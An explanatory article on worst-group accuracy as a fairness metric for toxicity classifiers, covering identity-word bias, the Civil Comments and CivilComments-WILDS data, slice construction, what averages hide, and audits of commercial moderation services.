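# Worst-group accuracy over identity-by-label slices as a fairness metric for toxicity classifiers

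## Toxicity classifiers and comments that mention identity groups

Toxicity classifiers score online comments by how likely readers are to find them rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to leave the conversation. Early classifiers gave harmless comments high scores because they contained a word such as "gay" or "Muslim". To detect this fault, researchers sort test comments into slices by the group of people a comment mentions and by whether it is toxic. They then report the classifier's lowest accuracy on any slice, called worst-group accuracy, as a fairness metric. CivilComments-WILDS, the standard benchmark, has 16 such slices.

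### From score to decision

The best-known toxicity classifier is Perspective API, a free online service that Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google, launched in 2017. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the service's traffic peaked at 500 million requests a day and that publishers including The New York Times and Vox Media built it into their comment systems. The classifier receives only a short piece of text, without earlier comments or information about the writer or recipient, and returns a number between 0 and 1.

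Whoever runs the comment section turns the classifier's score into a decision by picking a threshold, and the software flags every comment that scores above it. A comment that scores 0.62 is flagged at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7. A lower threshold catches more toxic comments but also flags more harmless ones. The classifier doesn't determine the right threshold, and Hartmann and colleagues found that researchers tended to choose theirs ad hoc, at 0.7 for instance, and often left it out of their papers.

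A classifier with a threshold can produce false positives, where it flags a harmless comment, and false negatives, where it misses a toxic one. A false positive on a comment about Muslims removes a harmless contribution to the discussion, quite possibly one by a Muslim, and if this happens often enough, the subject becomes hard to raise at all. A false negative leaves abuse up where the people it insults can read it. The same groups can suffer both errors. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective flagged LGBTQ content and reclaimed slurs too often and also missed much of the hate directed at marginalised groups.

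Who is harmed by a false positive depends on how the site uses the score. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical classifier that scores every comment containing "gay" above the threshold. If the site deletes high-scoring comments, the error harms people who want to use the word. If moderators review all comments before publication, starting with the highest scores, comments containing "gay" appear sooner and the others are delayed. If the site publishes the reviewed comments in one batch, the error may harm no author. The paper therefore distinguishes "unintended bias", a property of the model, from "fairness", which concerns the model's effect on people. Worst-group accuracy measures unintended bias, although papers commonly call it a fairness metric.

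### How an identity word becomes a sign of toxicity

Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw were the first to measure this fault. They trained a classifier on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's Talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Human raters had labeled each comment as toxic or non-toxic. The classifier gave high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man", an unintended result of the comments it was trained on.

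People who post abuse often aim it at particular groups, so the names of those groups appear more often in toxic comments than in others. On the Talk pages, "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall. Training repeatedly adjusts the classifier's weights to bring its scores closer, on average, to the raters' labels, and a simple rule that raises the score of any comment containing "gay" does this. This type of model can learn to distinguish insults from self-description, but it needs enough harmless comments containing the word for the simple rule to cause substantial error. The Talk pages had too few, so the classifier learned the simple rule. When a sentence contained little besides an identity word, its score depended on that word.

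Bayes' rule shows how strong the signal was:

P(toxic | word) = P(toxic) × P(word | toxic) / P(word)

About 9.6% of the test comments were toxic. If the same rate held in training, about 58% of the training comments containing "gay" were toxic (9.6% × 3 / 0.5). The table gives the word frequencies that Dixon and colleagues counted. Its last column gives the result of the same calculation for each word, which is rough for the rarer words because the frequencies are rounded.

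| Word | Share of toxic comments with the word | Share of all comments with the word | Implied toxic share of comments with the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.50% | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 38% |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 19% |
| white | 0.90% | 0.70% | 12% |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 11% |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.10% | 9% |

Most comments containing "gay" were labeled toxic, while the word "atheist" barely predicted toxicity. Some identity words are therefore much stronger shortcuts for predicting toxicity than others, and a single error rate for all comments that mention any identity would obscure the difference. Comment length made the problem worse because toxic comments tended to be short, which left short, harmless comments with identity words, such as "I am a gay man", especially scarce.

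If the imbalance causes the bias, adding harmless text that contains the affected words should reduce it. The team tested this by adding 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, chosen to even out the balance for each word at each length. A control model received 4,620 passages chosen at random. They tested both models on 77,000 sentences made by inserting identity terms into templates such as "I hate all ..." and "I am a ... person, ask me anything", then summed the gaps between each term's false positive rate and the overall rate. The sum fell by 29% with the balanced additions and rose by 5% with the random ones, while the model's ability to rank ordinary toxic comments above harmless ones barely changed. This is good evidence that the imbalance causes at least part of the bias. However, about 70% of the measured disparity remained, on sentences far simpler than most real comments, which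 suggests that rebalancing does not fully remove the bias.

### The Civil Comments data

Testing on real comments required a large dataset in which people had marked identity mentions. The comments came from Civil Comments, a commenting plugin for independent news sites. The plugin shut down in 2017 and left its archive open to researchers. The comments date from 2015 to 2017 and appeared on about 50 English-language news sites, according to the dataset's documentation in TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. Jigsaw then hired crowd raters to label them. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) introduced the resulting dataset of about 1.8 million comments with toxicity ratings, of which about 450,000 also have ratings for identity mentions.

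Raters labeled each comment's toxicity as "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" or "Not Toxic". "Toxic" meant rude or unreasonable enough to make a person somewhat likely to leave the discussion, and "Very Toxic" meant severely hateful or disrespectful, enough to make leaving very likely. Duchêne, Jamet and colleagues (2023) report in *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* that each comment went to about 10 raters, and some went to more than 100. A comment's toxicity value is the fraction of its raters who chose either of the two toxic options, so it does not measure severity. If all ten raters find a comment mildly rude, its value is 1.0, but if four find it hateful and six see nothing wrong, its value is 0.4.

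Researchers usually convert the fraction of raters who called a comment toxic into a yes-or-no label with a threshold of one half, which hides how much the raters disagreed. *Reading Between the Demographic Lines* (Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti, 2020) gives two examples. "Why would you assume that the nurses in this story were women?" has a value of 0.0 and counts as non-toxic. "This bitch is nuts. Who would read a book by a woman" has a value of 0.83 and counts as toxic. Both comments mention women, so a classifier has to use the rest of the text to tell them apart.

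For each identity category, raters answered a question such as "What genders are referenced in the comment?" by ticking all that applied from a list. The released data have 24 identity labels, covering gender, sexual orientation, religion, race or ethnicity, and disability. Because people judged the comments, a mention doesn't have to contain a particular word. For example, the phrase "same-sex marriage" can count as a reference to homosexuality. These votes also become fractions, but studies use different thresholds for what counts as a mention. Reichert and colleagues counted a mention if at least one rater ticked the box, whereas Duchêne and colleagues required more than half.

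Borkan and colleagues used earlier models to preselect some of the comments that received identity ratings, so that raters would see identity content often. The comments with identity ratings are therefore not a random sample of the archive and cannot be used to estimate how common identity mentions are on news sites. The preselection may also have shifted the toxicity rates among them. Reichert and colleagues describe the selection as random, but Borkan's team built the dataset and is the better authority on it.

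Those rates show the same imbalance as in the Talk pages. The share of toxic comments is 8.00% overall, but 13.68% for comments that mention women, 15.03% for men, 21.29% for transgender people, 22.77% for heterosexuality and 28.38% for homosexuality. The high rate for heterosexuality suggests that the topic of sexual orientation attracts hostile comments, whichever orientation is mentioned.

Most comments that mention homosexuality are harmless, even though 28.38% are toxic, so the mention alone should not push a score past 0.5. Combined with other weak signals, however, it can. The odds that a comment is toxic are about 0.087 to 1 overall and about 0.40 to 1 when it mentions homosexuality, which is about 4.6 times higher. Suppose the rest of a comment's wording, perhaps slightly heated, gives it a 20% chance of being toxic, or odds of 0.25 to 1. A classifier that treated the mention as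 separate evidence would multiply those odds by about 4.6, giving 1.14 to 1, or a probability of 53%. At a threshold of 0.5, it would flag the comment as toxic, whereas it would have passed the same wording without the mention.

Borkan's team used the new data to compare the first version of Perspective with a later one that Jigsaw trained with the rebalancing method. The later version did better for most identities on comments under 100 characters. Results changed much less across comments of all lengths, so the gains from rebalancing on template sentences may not have carried over to longer text. The remaining bias in both versions tended towards false positives, especially for comments that mentioned Black, gay or Jewish people.

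### Mention, author and target

An identity mention is a reference in the text to a demographic group. It does not show who wrote the comment or whom the comment attacks. For example, the invented reply "My Muslim neighbour has better manners than you, you moron" mentions Muslims but attacks another commenter, whose religion is unknown. The author could belong to any faith or none. If most raters called the reply toxic, it would count as a toxic comment that mentions Muslims, even though it praises the Muslim neighbour. In "I am a gay man", the author belongs to the group mentioned, if the sentence is true, and the comment attacks no one.

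The identity labels in Civil Comments record which groups a comment mentions. The archive contains no user ids, so researchers cannot group comments by author. The additional toxicity label "identity attack" gives the fraction of raters who saw such an attack but does not indicate which group was attacked. Raters also judged replies without seeing the parent comment, which would often have shown whom the writer was addressing.

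Papers on Civil Comments do not always distinguish between the identities a comment mentions, the identities it targets, and the identity of its author. Duchêne and colleagues write that the data give the "targeted identity" of some comments, but raters were asked only which identities the comment referenced. Reichert and colleagues write that classifiers often censor marginalised people who mention their own identities. That is plausible, but Civil Comments cannot test it because its labels describe the identities mentioned, not those of the authors. Bias against authors can also arise when a comment mentions no identity. Perspective over-flagged text in African American English, a dialect that a writer can use without naming any group, and a metric based on identity mentions has no slice that would reveal this error.

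### From Perspective to general language models

Jigsaw will shut down Perspective after December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. It is offering users no direct help with migration and attributes the closure to advances in AI and falling demand for a standalone tool. The closure matters to research because so many studies used Perspective to measure toxicity. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study it, and they have published its scores for 5.9 million texts so that later work can be compared with them. Some of Perspective's influence will continue through Detoxify, the most used open alternative, which was trained on datasets from Jigsaw's public competitions. Detoxify's developers warn in its documentation of bias against vulnerable minorities.

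General-purpose language models, which can judge a comment against written instructions, are taking over much of the work, but the identity-word shortcut persists. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services and found that they frequently relied on group terms such as "black" to predict hate speech. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for language models as moderators, includes a harmless sentence about coming out to one's parents. Two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, flagged it, but Gemma-2-9B did not. One sentence shows little about how often this happens, and larger models seem to do better. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) reports that larger models flagged fewer harmless Civil Comments than smaller ones of the same kind, though it compared comments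 with and without offensive words, not identity mentions.

*"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) found that language models also rely on shortcuts, over-flagging comments that contain "you" and other second-person words. Among clearly harmless comments, three or more such words raised the false positive rate of one model, Haiku, by a factor of 3.8 to 12.7, depending on the collection.

Meta is moving moderation to language models. *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the company wants AI to take over more than 90% of review for some content formats by the end of the year. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes employees' complaints that the new systems miss nuance and remove posts they should leave up. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made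 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers on average. Both accounts could be true, because the average can improve while mistakes increase on posts about a few groups.

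## How worst-group accuracy is computed

Researchers compute worst-group accuracy on comments that the classifier was not trained on. Most use the test set of CivilComments-WILDS, one of ten datasets in WILDS, a collection for testing models on data that differ from their training data. The test set contains 133,782 comments, all posted under articles that do not appear in the training set.

### The formula

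Let i stand for an identity and y for a label, toxic or non-toxic. The slice S(i, y) contains every test comment that mentions i and has the label y. Then:

accuracy(i, y) = comments in S(i, y) that the classifier gets right / all comments in S(i, y)

worst-group accuracy = the minimum of accuracy(i, y) over all i and y

CivilComments-WILDS uses eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. Pairing each identity with each of the two labels gives 16 slices. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026), a paper on making decisions from contaminated data, defines the same slices in set notation as {identity_j > 0} ∩ {y = k}, the comments that mention the j-th identity and have the label k, which is 1 for toxic and 0 for non-toxic.

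Each of these accuracies is also a familiar error statistic. In a toxic slice, the only correct decision is to flag the comment, so accuracy is the share of toxic comments that the classifier flags. In a non-toxic slice, the only correct decision is to leave the comment alone. Writing TP and FN for the toxic comments that the classifier catches and misses, and TN and FP for the harmless ones that it passes and flags:

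accuracy(i, toxic) = TP / (TP + FN) = true positive rate for i

accuracy(i, non-toxic) = TN / (TN + FP) = true negative rate for i

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the sixteen slice accuracies, which are the true positive and true negative rates for each of the eight identities.

One reason to take the minimum of the 16 values rather than, say, their average is that it limits how low overall accuracy can fall when the mix of groups changes. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2019) assumes that future data will contain the same groups as the training data, but in unknown proportions. Overall accuracy is then an average of the group accuracies, weighted by each group's share of the data. It cannot be lower than the worst group's accuracy, and it equals that accuracy when all the data come from the worst group. (The paper works with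 loss, the quantity that training reduces, but the argument is the same for accuracy.) A classifier with a worst-group accuracy of 70% would thus get at least 70% of comments right on any site whose comments were a mixture of the 16 slices, in any proportions, provided the comments within each slice resembled those in the test set. The bound does not cover comments that mention none of the eight identities.

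### Why each identity has two slices

A simpler measure would use one slice per identity and report the lowest of eight accuracies. An invented example shows the problem with it. Groups A and B each have 1,000 comments that mention them, 800 harmless and 200 toxic, and the classifier mislabels 100 comments in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless comments flagged | 90 of 800 | 10 of 800 |
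| Toxic comments missed | 10 of 200 | 90 of 200 |
| Accuracy on all 1,000 comments | 90% | 90% |
| True negative rate | 88.75% | 98.75% |
| True positive rate | 95% | 55% |

Without the split by label, the classifier's accuracy is 90% for both groups. Yet people who write about group A have harmless comments removed nine times as often as people who write about group B, while nearly half the toxic comments that mention group B stay up. With the split, the lowest accuracy is 55%. The CivilComments-WILDS paper uses 16 slices because two groups can have equal accuracy even when the classifier makes opposite kinds of errors on them.

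Splitting by label also changes how much each mistake counts. In the example, 90 mistakes are 11.25% of the 800 harmless comments but 45% of the 200 toxic ones. Toxic comments are the minority for every identity in the benchmark, so a missed toxic comment lowers its slice's accuracy more than a wrongly flagged harmless comment lowers its own.

### The 16 accuracies of one classifier

The benchmark's designers published all 16 values for a classifier built on DistilBERT, a small language model. They trained it with group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which gives more weight to whichever group currently has the highest loss. They used two training groups, toxic and non-toxic comments, so the training balanced the labels without using the identity mentions. They trained the classifier five times from different random starting points and averaged the results.

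The table lists these accuracies and the number of test comments in each slice. The last column, calculated from the other four, gives the accuracy for each identity without the split by label.

| Identity | Non-toxic comments | Accuracy | Toxic comments | Accuracy | Accuracy on both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 12,092 | 88.4% | 2,203 | 75.1% | 86.4% |
| Female | 14,179 | 90.0% | 2,270 | 73.7% | 87.8% |
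| LGBTQ | 3,210 | 76.0% | 1,216 | 73.7% | 75.4% |
| Christian | 12,101 | 92.6% | 1,260 | 69.2% | 90.4% |
| Muslim | 5,355 | 80.7% | 1,627 | 72.1% | 78.7% |
| Other religions | 2,980 | 87.4% | 520 | 72.0% | 85.1% |
| Black | 3,335 | 72.2% | 1,537 | 79.6% | 74.5% |
| White | 5,723 | 73.4% | 2,246 | 78.8% | 74.9% |

The lowest value is 69.2%, for toxic comments that mention Christians. The next three slices are nearly equal: toxic comments that mention other religions (72.0%), toxic comments that mention Muslims (72.1%) and non-toxic comments that mention Black people (72.2%).

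Splitting by label changes which identity ranks worst. Comments that mention Christians have the highest overall accuracy of any identity, 90.4%, slightly above the classifier's 90.2% on the whole test set. But the toxic comments among them are the worst slice, and the classifier misses 31% of them. Overall accuracy stays high because 12,101 of the 13,361 comments that mention Christians are harmless, and the classifier does well on those. With only eight slices, one per identity, Christians would have ranked highest and Black people lowest, at 74.5%.

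The 16 values also show that the classifier flags comments more readily for groups where toxic comments are more common. About 9% of the comments that mention Christians are toxic, compared with 32% of those that mention Black people. The classifier wrongly flags 7% of harmless comments that mention Christians and 28% of those that mention Black people, but it misses 31% of toxic comments that mention Christians and 20% of those that mention Black people. A classifier that treated the mention itself as evidence of toxicity would behave this way, although comments about some groups may also be harder to judge.

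With several training runs, researchers have to decide whether to average before or after taking the minimum. Averaging each slice over the five runs and then taking the minimum gives the 69.2% in the table. Taking the minimum within each run and then averaging gives 69.1%, which the designers list as the classifier's worst-group accuracy. The second result can never be higher than the first, and the two are equal only when the same slice is lowest in every run. Here they differ, so in at least one run the lowest slice was not toxic comments that mention Christians.

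### Comments in several slices, or in none

A comment belongs to one slice for each of the eight identities it mentions, and all of those slices share its label. For example, the dataset includes the harmless comment "What do Black and LGBT people have to do with bicycle licensing?", which raters marked as mentioning both groups. In a test set, it would count among both the non-toxic comments that mention Black people and the non-toxic comments that mention LGBTQ people. If the classifier flagged it, accuracy on each slice would drop by about 0.03 percentage points at the sizes in the table. Average accuracy would count the mistake only once.

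Researchers first studied group DRO on data without this overlap. One of the datasets that Sagawa and colleagues used consists of photographs of waterbirds and landbirds against water or land. Each photograph has one bird type and one background, so it belongs to exactly one of four groups. A comment can belong to several groups, but some researchers assign it to only one. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (Surana, 2026) counts each comment only under the first identity it mentions. If "first" refers to word order, the bicycle comment would count only for Black people, and a mistake on it would not affect the LGBTQ result.

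Another option is to drop such comments. *Quantifying disparities in intimate partner violence* (2021), a paper on correcting for underreporting that also analyses Civil Comments, excludes comments that mention both men and women when it compares the two. It does this to avoid counting a comment twice, and because a toxic comment need not be aimed at the group it mentions. If someone praises Christians in order to insult Muslims, the CivilComments-WILDS rule puts the comment in the toxic slices for both identities, and if the classifier misses it, the error counts equally in both slices. However, dropping these comments means that the measure ignores the mistakes a classifier makes when several identities appear together.

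At least 61,928 of the 133,782 test comments, or 46%, mention none of the eight identities and so belong to no slice. This is a minimum because the 16 slice sizes in the table add up to 71,854, and that total counts some comments more than once. One toxic comment outside the slices tells another user to learn to write a coherent sentence. A classifier could miss every insult like it and keep the same worst-group accuracy, so the metric cannot replace a test of how well the classifier works in general.

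### Why one number replaced the competition's score

Jigsaw first used these data in a public competition that ranked entries by a weighted combination of several metrics. After discussion with the creators of the original dataset, CivilComments-WILDS replaced this combination with worst-group accuracy, mainly because it is simpler. A reader can understand "the classifier gets 69% of the comments in its worst slice right" without knowing any weights.

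A second objection is that part of the competition score measured how well a classifier ranks toxic comments above harmless ones within each identity, and good ranking does not guarantee good decisions. Suppose that all harmless comments that mention Muslims score 0.6 and all toxic ones score 0.9. The ranking is perfect, but at a threshold of 0.5 the site flags all of these harmless comments, and it could avoid this only by setting a separate threshold for comments that mention Muslims. Worst-group accuracy is computed from the decisions, so in this case it would be zero.

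The designers acknowledged that, because the measure is simple, it treats missed abuse and wrongly removed comments as equally bad. A site that cares more about one than the other would want to weight them differently.

### What the minimum leaves out

If worst-group accuracy is 90%, the classifier is at least 90% accurate on all 16 slices. A reader who sees only a worst-group accuracy of 69.2% knows that one slice has that accuracy, but not which slice or how much higher accuracy is on the others.

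In the benchmark's own results, two models had the same worst-group accuracy, 69.2%, because of opposite errors. The designers first trained BERT, then used the same method on DistilBERT, a smaller model. BERT was least accurate on non-toxic comments that mention Black people, so its worst fault was removing harmless comments, while DistilBERT's was leaving toxic ones up. A site would raise its threshold to correct BERT's fault and lower it to correct DistilBERT's.

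The worst slice can change with the prompt even when the model stays the same. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) compares 36 prompts for classifying Civil Comments with a language model. Non-toxic comments that mention white people were the worst slice for 16 of the prompts, a different slice was worst for another 16, and the remaining four did worst on one of two toxic slices. When one prompt scores higher than another, the two scores may therefore measure accuracy on different groups of comments. The study assigns each comment to a single identity, so its values are not comparable with those of the benchmark, but the same problem would arise with overlapping slices.

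Results tables do not always show which slice had the lowest accuracy. For example, a table in *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on finding shortcuts in text classifiers, lists a worst-group accuracy of 58.97% for BERT and 55.66% for RoBERTa, a related model, after standard training. Readers can't tell from these figures alone whether both models did worst on the same slice.

The minimum also doesn't reflect how many slices have low accuracy. In the group DRO results above, seven of the 16 slices are below 75%. A classifier with 69.2% in one slice and 95% in the other 15 would get the same score, and so would one with 69.2% in every slice, even though it would be equally accurate for every identity. A low worst-group accuracy is therefore not enough to show that a classifier is biased against a particular group, since the classifier may simply be bad at detecting toxicity.

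The size of a slice also doesn't affect the score. The lowest accuracy is 69.2%, on toxic comments that mention Christians, where the classifier misses about 390 comments. It wrongly flags about 1,520 harmless comments that mention white people, but that slice has no effect on the score because its accuracy is higher, at 73.4%. As a result, worst-group accuracy can rise even when the classifier makes more errors overall. If a new version raised accuracy on the toxic Christian slice from 69.2% to 72.0% and lowered accuracy on non-toxic comments that mention women from 90.0% to 72.0%, with everything else unchanged, it would catch about 35 more toxic comments and wrongly flag about 2,550 more harmless ones, yet its worst-group accuracy would rise by 2.8 points.

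Comparing slices beyond the worst one can recover some of the missing information. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2021) proposes choosing the models with the smallest worst-group error, then among those the ones with the smallest second-worst error, and so on. By this rule, DistilBERT would beat BERT in the example above, because its second-lowest slice accuracy is 72.0% and BERT's is 71.2%.

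The rule is fragile, however, as Diana and colleagues show with an example of two classifiers and three groups. The first classifier has error rates of 50%, 50% and 0% on the three groups, and the second has error rates of just over 50%, 0% and 50%. Strictly applied, the rule selects the first classifier, because its worst error is slightly smaller. But if one tolerates that tiny excess, one can choose between the two classifiers by coin toss for each case, which gives error rates of about 50%, 25% and 25%. Accepting a negligible increase in the worst error thus halves the second-worst and raises the third from 0% to 25%. Real accuracies are never known precisely enough to distinguish such small differences. Across training runs, the 69.2% figures have standard deviations of 1.3 points for BERT and 2.0 for DistilBERT, so their tie is an accident of rounding and averaging. Diana and colleagues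 therefore developed a version of the rule that tolerates small errors.

Averaging the few lowest accuracies is more robust than using only the lowest. Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Stylized Meta-Album* on images they had redrawn in different artistic styles, with one group for each pairing of subject and style. As the number of groups grew, the lowest accuracy on some difficult datasets fell close to zero for most training methods and no longer helped distinguish good settings from bad ones. On a set of texture images with 16 or more groups, choosing settings by the average of the three worst groups gave higher worst-group accuracy in the final test than choosing them by worst-group accuracy itself. With 64 groups, even ordinary average accuracy was a slightly better guide. Averaging may help less with toxicity classifiers, since their lowest accuracies on CivilComments-WILDS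 are far from zero.

Averaging the three lowest slice accuracies still does not show which slices they come from. The average is 71.1% for DistilBERT and 71.0% for BERT, but DistilBERT's three worst slices all consist of toxic comments, while two of BERT's consist of harmless comments that mention Black or white people.

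## What average accuracy hides

The first published gap between average and worst-group accuracy on these data appeared in 2021, when the CivilComments-WILDS benchmark was released. The classifier was a DistilBERT model trained on 269,038 comments with empirical risk minimization (ERM), the standard method, which minimizes average loss over the training data. Averaged over five training runs with different random seeds, it classified 92.2% of the test comments correctly, but its worst-group accuracy was 56.0%.

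The classifier was less accurate on toxic comments than on harmless ones. Among toxic comments that mention other religions, a category that includes Jews, Hindus, Buddhists and atheists, its accuracy was 57.4%, so it missed more than four in ten. (The worst-group figure is slightly lower, probably because the designers took the minimum within each run before averaging across runs.) Standard training counts every comment equally, and most comments are harmless, so a model can greatly reduce its average loss while still missing much of the abuse. DistilBERT is small and old by current standards, but the same reasoning applies to any classifier.

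### How little one slice weighs

When accuracy changes in one slice, the average changes in proportion to that slice's share of the test set:

change in average accuracy = (comments in the slice / all test comments) × change in slice accuracy

Toxic comments that mention other religions make up 520 of the 133,782 test comments, or 0.39%. The classifier catches 57.4% of them. If it also caught the remaining 220 or so, average accuracy would rise by 0.0039 × 42.6, or about 0.17 percentage points. If it missed all 520, average accuracy would fall only from 92.2% to 92.0%.

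The table shows the same calculation for a selection of slices, with a change of 10 points in each.

| Comments | Number | Share of test set | Effect of 10 points on the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, other religions | 520 | 0.39% | 0.04 points |
| Toxic, Christian | 1,260 | 0.94% | 0.09 points |
| Toxic, Black | 1,537 | 1.15% | 0.11 points |
| Toxic, female | 2,270 | 1.70% | 0.17 points |
| Non-toxic, Black | 3,335 | 2.49% | 0.25 points |
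| Non-toxic, Muslim | 5,355 | 4.00% | 0.40 points |
| Non-toxic, female | 14,179 | 10.60% | 1.06 points |
| In no slice | at least 61,928 | at least 46.3% | at least 4.63 points |

Toxic comments that mention women are the largest toxic slice, but they make up less than 2% of the test set. Raising accuracy by one percentage point on the comments that mention none of the eight identities would raise the average by at least 0.46 points, more than correcting every error in the slice for other religions would.

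An average accuracy of 92.2% also means about 10,435 mistakes. Thirteen of the 16 slices each contain fewer comments than that, so a classifier could be wrong on every comment in any one of them and still reach the same average. Even in the largest slice, non-toxic comments that mention women, accuracy could be as low as 26%.

Choosing between models by average accuracy can favor the one with lower worst-group accuracy. Retraining DistilBERT with equal weight on toxic and non-toxic comments raised worst-group accuracy to 69.2% but lowered average accuracy to 89.8%.

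### A classifier that never flags anything

An average accuracy above 90% does not by itself show that a classifier detects any toxic comments. About 8% of comments in the Civil Comments archive are toxic, so a classifier that labeled every comment non-toxic would be about 92% accurate. Its accuracy would be 100% in every non-toxic slice and 0% in every toxic one, so its worst-group accuracy would be zero. The 92% is not directly comparable with DistilBERT's 92.2%, because the benchmark uses only comments with identity ratings, and their toxic share may differ.

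Accuracy for each identity, without a split by label, also fails to expose a classifier that labels every comment non-toxic. That classifier would be right on 90.6% of the test comments that mention Christians. A DistilBERT classifier trained with group DRO was right on slightly fewer, 90.4%, although it caught 69% of the toxic ones. On comments that mention other religions, the two would tie at 85.1%.

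If a classifier flagged every comment, its average accuracy would be 8% and its worst-group accuracy would again be zero. Average accuracy makes this failure obvious but hides the failure of a classifier that flags nothing, because harmless comments are so much more common.

### Why different models fail on different slices

A newer paper, *Fisher-Glass Learning* (Mansouri, 2026), reports an even lower worst-slice accuracy of 44.0%, on non-toxic comments that mention Black people. This time the errors are false positives. The classifier flagged 56% of these comments as toxic, which would be about 1,870 of the 3,335 in the benchmark's test set.

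The classifier is a logistic regression, which gives each word and each pair of adjacent words a fixed weight, adds up the weights of those that appear in a comment, and converts the total into a probability. It used up to 50,000 words and pairs, and rarer ones counted for more. The 44.0% therefore describes a simple, old type of classifier and does not show how well neural language models performed in 2026. Mansouri also compared 18 groups instead of the benchmark's 16, though the lowest-scoring group is among the usual 16.

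Mansouri's training gave toxic and non-toxic comments equal total weight, which pushes errors towards false positives. The rates in the Civil Comments archive show how. Balancing the two labels raises the overall odds that a comment is toxic to 1 to 1, which multiplies the odds for each identity by about 11.5:

| Comments | Odds with standard training | Odds with balanced labels |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.087 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
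| Mention women | 0.16 to 1 | 1.8 to 1 |
| Mention homosexuality | 0.40 to 1 | 4.6 to 1 |

At a threshold of 0.5, a classifier flags a comment when the odds that it is toxic exceed 1 to 1. With standard training, the rest of the wording has to multiply the odds by 2.5 for a comment that mentions homosexuality to be flagged, and by 6.3 for one that mentions women. Mildly worded abuse often doesn't raise the odds that much, so toxic slices tend to have the lowest accuracy. With balanced labels, the classifier flags both comments unless the rest of the wording lowers the odds, by a factor of 4.6 for homosexuality or 1.8 for women. Accuracy then falls on harmless slices, especially for the groups with the highest share of toxic comments. These figures are rough because they treat the mention and the rest of the wording as separate evidence, but a logistic regression on words works in much the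 same way.

Balancing alone does not explain an accuracy as low as 44.0%, because the DistilBERT classifier trained with group DRO also balanced the two labels and reached 72.2% on the same slice. Much of the difference probably comes from the logistic regression's fixed weights. It adds the same amount for "black" in an insult as in a sentence about a school, and its only context comes from word pairs. DistilBERT processes each word together with the words around it, so it can give the mention somewhat less weight when the rest of the comment is harmless.

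High accuracy in a slice can also come from a shortcut. Mansouri demonstrates this with an image classifier and the waterbird and landbird photographs from the earlier work on group DRO. The classifier was right on 92.0% of waterbirds pictured against water. Mansouri then cut out the birds and placed them on new backgrounds. Accuracy on the same birds was 93.2% against other water backgrounds but 40.6% against land, which shows that the classifier had been relying heavily on the water.

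An identity mention can help a toxicity classifier in the same way. This may be why DistilBERT with group DRO had its highest accuracy among the eight toxic slices on comments that mention Black people, and its lowest accuracy among the eight non-toxic slices on comments that mention the same group.

### Five commercial moderation services

*Lost in Moderation*, a 2025 audit by Hartmann and colleagues, provides the most detailed evidence on commercial products. They tested services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Perspective, between March and August 2024. They took the texts from four datasets: Civil Comments, HateXplain (short, explicit hate speech), the Social Bias Inference Corpus (stereotypes and implied insults) and ToxiGen (mostly machine-written statements that imply hatred without slurs). The audit covered Asian, Black, disabled, female, Jewish, Latinx, LGBTQIA+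 and Muslim people.

In each dataset, the team used equal numbers of toxic and harmless texts, so accuracy weights both kinds of error equally, whereas on a real site most comments are harmless. The table shows the results on Civil Comments. Its last column, calculated from the two error rates, gives the accuracy each service would have if 8% of comments were toxic.

| Service | Harmless comments flagged | Toxic comments missed | Accuracy, half toxic | Accuracy, 8% toxic |
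|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 92.2% | 92.5% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 87.8% | 95.3% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 78.6% | 82.2% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 75.8% | 79.0% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 69.9% | 46.1% |

Amazon has the highest accuracy when half the comments are toxic, but Perspective is more accurate than Amazon when 8% are. Among 1,000 comments, 80 of them toxic, Perspective would wrongly flag about 30 and miss 17, while Amazon would wrongly flag 69 and miss 6. At 8%, the services from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google would all be less accurate on average than software that never flagged anything. All five services would probably do worse on real comments, because the audit used only Civil Comments on which the raters agreed.

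Error rates also depend on the kind of text. On ToxiGen, Perspective flagged 1.2% of harmless statements but missed 75.4% of hateful ones, while Amazon flagged 7.2% and missed 51.9%. Both services did far better on Civil Comments, where the abuse is more explicit.

#### Which groups the services failed

Hartmann and colleagues found that the services over-moderated content about Black, LGBTQIA+, Jewish and Muslim people, as well as reclaimed slurs and counter-speech (replies that oppose hatred and often quote it). The services more often missed hate against disabled, Asian and Latinx people. They made both errors with LGBTQIA+ people, flagging harmless content about them and missing coded hatred against them.

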